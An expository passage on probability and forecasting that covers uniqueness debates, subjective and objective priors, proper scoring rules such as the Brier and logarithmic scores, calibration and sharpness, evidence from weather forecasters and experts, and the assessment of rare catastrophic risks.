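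Uniqueness is harder to believe for exact probabilities than for a choice between believing something, disbelieving it and suspending judgment. If the pump records make 15% reasonable, it would be odd if they made 15.1% unreasonable. Kelly, who summarizes his argument against Uniqueness in *Online Papers*, has written elsewhere that it is most plausible when those three options are the only ones. People also have to balance learning quickly against the risk of being misled by a fluke, and the records of 40 pumps don't show how cautious to be. With two kinds of outcome, Carnap's formula turns 3 failures in 40 into a probability of 9.5% if the caution parameter is 2, and 21.7% if it is 20.

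Uniqueness is a claim about every body of evidence, so a single exception would refute it. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* mentions Schoenfield's candidate for an exception, belief in God, but defends uniqueness by arguing that permissivists cannot explain why some cases allow several answers or how many they allow. A subjectivist who requires only coherence can reply that every coherent number is allowed, but this would permit someone to give the president a 0.999 probability of turning into a prairie dog. Permissivists who want to rule that out and still allow both 9.5% and 22% have to say where the limit is, and so far they have no general rule.

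Ginger Schultheis raised a problem about such limits in 2018. Suppose a juror is certain that the reasonable probabilities of guilt lie between 30% and 70%, but is not sure that they extend all the way to either end. If she says 70%, she risks being unreasonable. A number nearer the middle would be safer, so it seems she should move. In *Uniqueness and Modesty*, Bradley (2021) thinks that permissivists can plausibly block the argument, and that the issue depends on whether people should be certain that their own probabilities are rational. A juror who is certain her own 70% is reasonable takes no risk by keeping it.

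Mueller's view that a person's total experience should fix her probability is a form of uniqueness. He reasoned that people have only the experience they have, and "must assign some probability". Fuchs and Stacey deny that even one person has a single right number. They see a probability as a guess she makes after considering as much as her time and mental capacity allow. D'Agostini adds that no two people have the same state of knowledge, because no two brains are identical, and he calls Jaynes's goal naive and of little practical relevance.

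These replies show that two real people never have exactly the same evidence, but they don't refute uniqueness, because there could still be one right number for each person's evidence. The better objection is that nobody has found a method for calculating that number. Jaynes's method, maximum entropy, requires someone to choose the list of possibilities first, and Williamson includes dependence on language among the challenges to objective Bayesianism. Even if the engineer and her colleague both believed in uniqueness, they could keep saying 9.5% and 22%, each convinced that the other was unreasonable. De Finetti did not expect such a method. Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, reports that de Finetti argued against the idea, which began with Keynes, that evidence dictates the one rational probability.

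### Replacing the words

In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015) propose that statisticians largely stop using the words "subjective" and "objective". They would replace "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. An analysis can have all of these virtues at once, whereas people usually assume that more objectivity means less subjectivity. The virtues do sometimes conflict, as consensus does with a variety of perspectives.

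One example is a drug study in which the researchers wrote a note to explain each prior. They were "pretty sure" that one average was between 40 and 60. For another quantity, the only reason they gave was "that's what we were given earlier". Anyone who doubts the results can start by questioning the second prior.

Hennig and a colleague faced a frame choice when they sorted American households into groups by savings and other characteristics. They had to decide how different two amounts of savings are. They measured savings of x dollars as log(x + c), where c is a constant they had to choose. If c is 1, the difference between no savings and $100 is as large as the difference between $100 and $10,000. If c is 200, the first difference is only about a ninth of the second. Gelman and Hennig do not think there is a true value of c. A researcher who wants to treat people with no savings as a special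 group has a reason to choose 1, and should give that reason.

Robert (2017), in *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, doubts that new terms will make things clearer for everyday users of statistics, and does not consider consensus a necessary virtue. Kadane shares the reservation about consensus and cites the hurricanes as a case where pressure to agree would do harm. Gelman answers that people could agree that nobody knows. Kadane replies that this might hide real differences of opinion, and that it is better for people to state their opinions and their reasons. Hennig says he never meant consensus under pressure, only the kind that survives free criticism.

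Kadane's advice is more useful for the pump. "We don't know" would not help the manager decide about the standby pump. From two numbers and the reasons for them, the manager can see that the whole dispute is about the priors and that a longer record would probably end it. Sprenger (2017), in *Comment on “Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics”*, makes the general point that being open about subjective assumptions lets people criticize each other's assumptions.

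The engineer and her colleague may therefore both be entitled to their numbers, but they still have to defend them. The manager can ask the engineer to justify her uniform prior and ask the colleague where his eight imaginary failures and two successes came from. If they represent ten real pumps at a plant that handled seawater, the engineer can argue that seawater is much harder on pumps than the water here. If the colleague cannot name a source, his probabilities are still coherent, but the manager has little reason to spend $2,000 on his opinion.

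## Checking probabilities against outcomes

As with the chance of rain, a single outcome can refute a probability of 0 or 1, but not the engineer's 9.5% or her colleague's 22%. De Finetti still thought people should compare their probabilities with events. He wrote in 1962, in a passage Dawid quotes, that the comparison "may be an element influencing my further judgment". A few hundred forecasts can reveal much more about the person who made them than a single forecast can.

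### Penalties that reward honesty

The Brier score, which the hospital used to compare its two models, averages the penalty (x − q)² over all forecasts, where q is the stated probability and x is the outcome, 1 or 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the engineer and her colleague, the scores are:

| Stated probability | This pump fails | This pump works | 8 of 100 such pumps fail | 20 of 100 such pumps fail |
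|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engineer, 9.5% | 0.819 | 0.009 | 0.074 | 0.171 |
| Colleague, 22% | 0.608 | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.160 |

After one pump, the score only rewards whoever leaned towards what happened. After 100, it favours whoever was closer to the observed frequency.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. Suppose someone's probability is p, but she states q. She expects a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, which comes to

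p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is 0 if q = p and positive otherwise, so her expected penalty is lowest if she is honest. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were simply the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 15% would expect a penalty of 0.255 if she said 15% but only 0.15 if she said 0%. She would do best to round every probability to 0% or 100%.

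Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if that probability was 0, so the score enforces Cromwell's rule. Dawid points out that someone who states different probabilities for the same event under the Brier and logarithmic scores could have had a lower total penalty whether or not the event happened.

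A proper scoring rule ensures honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their average score. In a contest with one prize and hundreds of entrants, exaggerating may improve a forecaster's chance of winning, because a cautious forecaster will rarely come first. Someone who profits if the pump fails also has a reason to misstate the probability of failure, and the same problem arises with bets.

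### An argument for coherence without bets

De Finetti used the Brier score to give a second argument for the rules of probability. In Dawid's version, someone gives an event a probability of 80% and gives its not occurring 40%, and receives a penalty for each number. A coherent pair would have done better in either case:

| Stated probabilities | Total penalty if it occurs | Total penalty if it does not |
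|---|---:|---:|
| 80% and 40% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.18 | 0.98 |

We can see why by plotting the two numbers as a point on a graph. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), where the event occurs, to (0, 1), where it doesn't. The total penalty is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the end of the line that represents what happened. Moving the point to the nearest place on the line brings it closer to both ends and, by Pythagoras' theorem, lowers the penalty for either outcome by the same amount, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

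If a set of probabilities is coherent, no other set scores better whatever happens. If one did, someone who held the coherent probabilities would expect it to score better than their own. This is impossible, because honest reporting has been proved to minimize the expected penalty.

In 1998 the American philosopher James Joyce developed this into an argument about belief alone. People want their beliefs to be accurate, and for any incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible situation. The argument doesn't depend on anyone caring about money, so it avoids the complaint that Dutch books concern practical losses.

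Whether coherent probabilities are more accurate than incoherent ones depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose exactly one of three pumps will fail first and an assessor gives each a probability of 1/3. If the penalty were the total distance between her probabilities and the outcome (1 for the pump that fails first, 0 for the others), she would receive 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever pump failed. An assessor who gave all three a probability of 0, even though one must fail first, would receive only 1. Joyce set out conditions on a measure of accuracy that exclude this distance penalty, but a critic can ask whether anyone would accept those conditions without already wanting coherence. A better reason to reject the penalty is that it rewards people for misreporting their beliefs.

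The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different worry in 2012. The only coherent pairs that score better than "80% and 40%" whether or not the event occurs give the event a probability between about 68% and 71%. But the person may have excellent evidence for the 80% and have been careless only about the 40%. She should then change to 80% and 20%, even though that pair would score worse than her original one if the event did not occur. So the accuracy argument, like the Dutch book, can show that something is wrong with a set of numbers without showing which number is wrong.

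### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone is not a sufficient test of a forecaster. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, if it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Their average squared errors are 0.25 and 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 respectively, and the second forecaster is far more useful to anyone making plans that depend on the weather.

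Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate two skills. One is sorting days into groups that are alike. The other is labelling each group with the right probability. The Brier score is the sum of a penalty for each:

Brier score = calibration penalty + refinement penalty.

The calibration penalty is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the frequency in its group. The refinement penalty is the average of r(1 − r), where r is the frequency of rain in the group, so it is 0 if every group is all wet or all dry. Forecasts that separate wet days from dry ones well are called sharp or refined. Four forecasters in this place might score as follows:

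| Forecaster | Calibration penalty | Refinement penalty | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, calibrated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Says 75% before every wet day, 25% before every dry day | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 100% before every wet day, 0% before every dry day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third forecaster is badly calibrated but still beats the calibrated forecaster who says 90% or 10%. Anyone who noticed that it always rains after a forecast of 75% could correct the number, but nobody could make a constant forecast of 50% useful.

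Foster and Hart show that such corrections work even while forecasts are coming in. Their method replaces each day's forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the next forecast of 70% becomes 40%. Over a long series, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration penalty, whatever the weather does. A forecaster needs to know about the weather to sort days well by their chance of rain, but anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can make this correction.

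With short records, luck can look like bad calibration. Dawid gives an example with 14 forecasts, whose total Brier penalty is about 2.77. Poor calibration accounts for 0.69 of this, mostly because the forecaster said 50% twice and both events happened. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used the same numbers would average a calibration penalty of about 1.10 from chance alone, so the record is no evidence against this forecaster.

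### Weather forecasters

The best evidence that people can produce calibrated probabilities comes from meteorology. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes work with four experienced forecasters at the US National Weather Service office in Denver. Two of them repeatedly divided the possible high and low temperatures into equally likely parts, as the engineer could do with the pump's lifetime. This produced a range with a 50% probability of containing the actual temperature and a wider range with a 75% probability.

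Between August 1972 and March 1973, these two forecasters made 132 such forecasts. The temperature fell inside the 50% range 45% of the time and inside the 75% range 73% of the time, and both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The 50% ranges averaged about 6°F wide and the 75% ranges about 12°F, which was narrow enough to be informative.

Rain forecasts have also matched outcomes well. Dawid reproduces a chart of 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts from Chicago between 1972 and 1976, in which the frequency of rain closely follows the stated probability. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both.

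A much larger study found a small bias. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected forecasts from the National Weather Service's website for 734 places over two years:

| Season and lead time | Forecasts | Average forecast | Frequency of rain or snow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October–March, one day ahead | 222,717 | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| October–March, three days ahead | 217,743 | 16.8% | 21.8% |
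| April–September, one day ahead | 248,348 | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| April–September, three days ahead | 247,564 | 15.8% | 21.9% |

The forecasts were too low on average, and the gap was larger three days ahead. Part of the gap may arise because the website left 0% forecasts and most 10% forecasts blank, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, as most readers probably would. Matching averages would not prove calibration, because forecasts that are too high on some days can offset those that are too low on others.

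Weather forecasters' predictions are still scored regularly. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from a weather research institute in Colorado, summarizes the US National Hurricane Center's results for 2025. The center's forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go were more accurate than the 2020–2024 average at every lead time, but its forecasts of their strength lost accuracy when storms intensified quickly. These forecasts are single best estimates rather than probabilities, so the results measure skill but not calibration.

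### Experts who are too sure

Meteorologists forecast similar events daily and learn the answer within hours. Experts without that advantage are often overconfident. In 1976 Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven well-known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range they judged 50% likely to contain the answer, and none of the ranges did. However, all seven were judging the same embankment, so one unexpected patch of clay could have made them all wrong.

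Over about ten years, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts from chief financial officers of American companies. The officers gave ranges that they thought had an 80% probability of containing the stock market's return over the following year. The actual return was inside the range 36% of the time. Many officers forecast the same year's return, so the sample is less informative than the same number of independent forecasts would be, but the gap between 80% and 36% is too large to dismiss.

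Practice and feedback seem to help. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested this in the Good Judgment Project, their entry in forecasting tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about elections, wars, treaties and economies. Most of the questions were resolved within a year. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, and graded their forecasts with the Brier score.

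About an hour of training on reference classes and common biases improved scores by around 10%. Working in teams also helped. After each year the researchers put roughly the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in teams together. The superforecasters kept their lead the next year, which luck cannot explain, because most would then have dropped back to the average. Some of the lead must be due to better teammates and greater effort, since superforecasters also revised their forecasts more often.

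A good forecasting record does not guarantee success on unfamiliar questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject specialists about longer-term risks and technologies, including whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.3% and the AI specialists' was 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This one result does not prove either estimate wrong, but the superforecasters had also given low probabilities to the progress that AI made on several other tests.

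### Weighting experts by test questions

An analyst can test experts before relying on them, instead of trusting their reputations. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts estimate quantities from their own field that the analyst knows and they don't. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

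With 20 questions, a calibrated expert should find about one answer below her low value, one above her high value, and nine in each of the two ranges between. Cooke's calibration score is approximately the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with two answers below, two above and eight in each middle range scores about 0.62. A second expert with four answers below, five above, six in one middle range and five in the other scores about 0.0009. The analyst weights each expert by her score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets several hundred times as much weight as the second.

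Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and checked the weighted forecasts on the rest. They scored the forecasts on calibration combined with informativeness, which is higher for narrower forecasts. The weighted forecasts beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies because they were about twice as informative, although the simple average was somewhat better calibrated. An analyst who is most worried about false precision may therefore prefer the simple average. She also has to make another choice of reference class by judging whether the test questions resemble the one she needs answered.

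### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run by choosing each forecast partly at random. This works even if an opponent controls the weather, provided the opponent fixes each day's weather before the forecast is chosen. An opponent who knew the forecast first could prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

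A simple version of the method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The forecaster keeps a record of how often it rained after each one. If the frequency after some forecast matches it, she uses that forecast again. Otherwise she looks for two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained more than 40% of the time after the first and less than 50% of the time after the second. Such a pair must exist, because it cannot rain less than 0% of the time or more than 100%.

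She then picks one of the two at random. Depending on her pick, rain will either worsen the record for 40% or improve the record for 50%, and a dry day will do the opposite. With suitable odds for each pick, the expected harm and benefit almost cancel whether or not it rains, so her calibration errors stay small, up to the spacing between the permitted forecasts. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) shows that she doesn't need to randomize if the test blends days with nearly equal forecasts instead of treating 40% and 41% as separate groups.

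*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes an even simpler way to pass a weaker test, which requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 0% on the first day, and after that says 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it did not. Over 100 days, the average forecast will be within one percentage point of the frequency. Yet if wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, every forecast will be completely wrong and the Brier score will be 1, the worst possible.

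Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. A forecaster cannot bring the score down to 0 just by keeping track of past forecasts and outcomes. If each day's rain were like a fair coin toss, no forecaster could get a long-run score below 0.25. When rain is not like a coin toss, getting a lower score requires noticing real patterns.

A knowledgeable forecaster can also exploit a calibration test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) considers forecasters, such as financial analysts, who may gain from their clients' decisions. Suppose half of an analyst's stocks have a 90% probability of rising and half have 30%, and clients buy any stock he rates above 50%. If he gives every stock a 60% probability, he is calibrated, and his clients buy them all and pay him commission on each. They could catch him only by comparing his Brier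 score with that of a forecaster who distinguished between the two groups.

### How to group the forecasts

To check calibration, someone first has to decide which forecasts belong together. The usual choice is to group forecasts with the same stated probability, but a farmer might care about forecasts for the coast, or for harvest time. Forecasts can pass separate tests and still fail a combined one, as *Predictions as statements and decisions* observes. Imagine equal numbers of forecasts of each kind, followed by rain at these frequencies:

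| Place | After a forecast of 40% | After a forecast of 60% | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coast | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Inland | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly when grouped by stated probability. They also match when grouped by place, since both the forecasts and the frequency average 50% in each place. But when grouped by both, they are off by ten percentage points in each of the four groups. On the coast they are useless, because the event happens half the time whichever probability was forecast. The forecasts' grade therefore depends on how they are grouped, which is the reference class problem again.

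One response is to require calibration on every group of forecasts that a computable rule could pick out using information available beforehand. Dawid's example is the forecasts above 60% for prime-numbered weekdays that follow two wet and two dry days. He proved that if two computable series of forecasts both pass all such tests, the difference between them approaches 0. An endless record would therefore seem to determine objective probabilities, at least relative to the information that the forecasters use. However, nobody has such a record, and no computable method is guaranteed to find forecasts that pass. Dawid concludes that these probabilities may exist even if we can never discover them.

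In practice, people have to choose a few groups. Höltgen thinks they should choose according to what they plan to do with the forecasts.

### When to carry an umbrella

In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1, getting soaked without one is a loss of 3, and the other two combinations are no loss. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it. These are equal when p is 25%, so it is better to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is above that. Someone who minds a soaking less can use the same forecasts with a higher threshold.

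The rule minimizes *expected* cost, but people care about how wet they actually get. Calibration connects the two. Over 100 days, half of them wet, a person who follows the 25% rule would incur these costs:

| Forecaster | Days with umbrella | Needless umbrellas | Soakings | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Says 90% or 10%, calibrated | 50 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Always says 50%, calibrated | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
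| Sorts days as well as the first, but says 60% or 40% | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With the calibrated forecasts of 90% and 10%, the person could have worked out the total of 20 in advance, without knowing which days would be wet. Höltgen proves more generally that if forecasts are calibrated on each group of events that matter equally to someone, the expected costs add up to the actual total. When every day matters equally, the forecasts only need to be calibrated at each stated probability, and no other threshold would have given a lower total than 25%.

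The requirement is stricter if some days matter more than others. A person who minds getting soaked only when she has a job interview needs forecasts that are calibrated on interview days. She would need perfect forecasts to be sure of choosing the best possible combination of days.

Perdomo and Recht are much less impressed by calibration. They grant that it helps people communicate, because "70%" then means the same thing to the forecaster and the public, but write that it otherwise "doesn't mean much". Forecasts of 50% for a string of random bits are calibrated but don't help with decisions. They add that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

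Höltgen replies that even a calibrated forecaster who knows only the overall frequency helps people choose the better constant policy, such as always carrying an umbrella. The third row of the table illustrates a stronger reply. Its forecaster separates wet days from dry ones as well as the first does, but the labels are wrong, so the user pays 50 instead of 20. Calibration also lets people compare the likely results of different policies before adopting one.

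Höltgen has the stronger argument when forecasters have something to communicate. Perdomo and Recht are right that calibration cannot identify which forecasters do, and Höltgen agrees that sharpness also matters. He adds that algorithms that correct only for past errors often settle near the overall frequency, which leaves users with forecasts like those in the second row of the table.

Both sides need an assumption about the future. Höltgen's argument is about samples. If a method's average forecast is 20 percentage points too high over a large population of cases, it would be less than 5 points too high in at most about 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases. A good record over 500 cases is therefore strong evidence that the method has no such bias in the population. The record cannot establish whether next year's cases will come from the same population, so that requires a separate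 judgment.

### Rare and grave events

Scores are least helpful for rare disasters, which are often the events people most want to get right. Suppose one analyst gives a catastrophic gas explosion at a plant a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year and another gives it 1 in 10,000. After 100 years without an explosion, the evidence favours the lower figure by only about 1.09 to 1. In each quiet year, their Brier penalties differ by less than one millionth. If the plant explodes, the penalties are 0.998 and 0.9998, almost the same despite the tenfold difference between the forecasts. The logarithmic score separates the analysts better, at 6.9 and 9.2, but that comparison still relies on a single event.

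Höltgen admits that someone who makes only a few momentous decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, cannot expect forecasts to be calibrated over so few cases. He thinks good calibration on other cases still gives her some reason, though perhaps a weak one, to trust a forecast. He also thinks it may be sensible for her to avoid risks more than the expected losses alone would suggest.

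The analysts can at least forecast more frequent events, such as small leaks, failed valve tests and delayed alarms at many plants, and score the forecasts within a few years. An analyst who says 1% for valve failures that happen 5% of the time should revise any explosion estimate that depends on valves. But a good score on valves does not test the assumption that an escaping cloud of gas will ignite before it reaches the neighbours. For that assumption, the analysts still have to rely on the strength of the knowledge behind their estimate.
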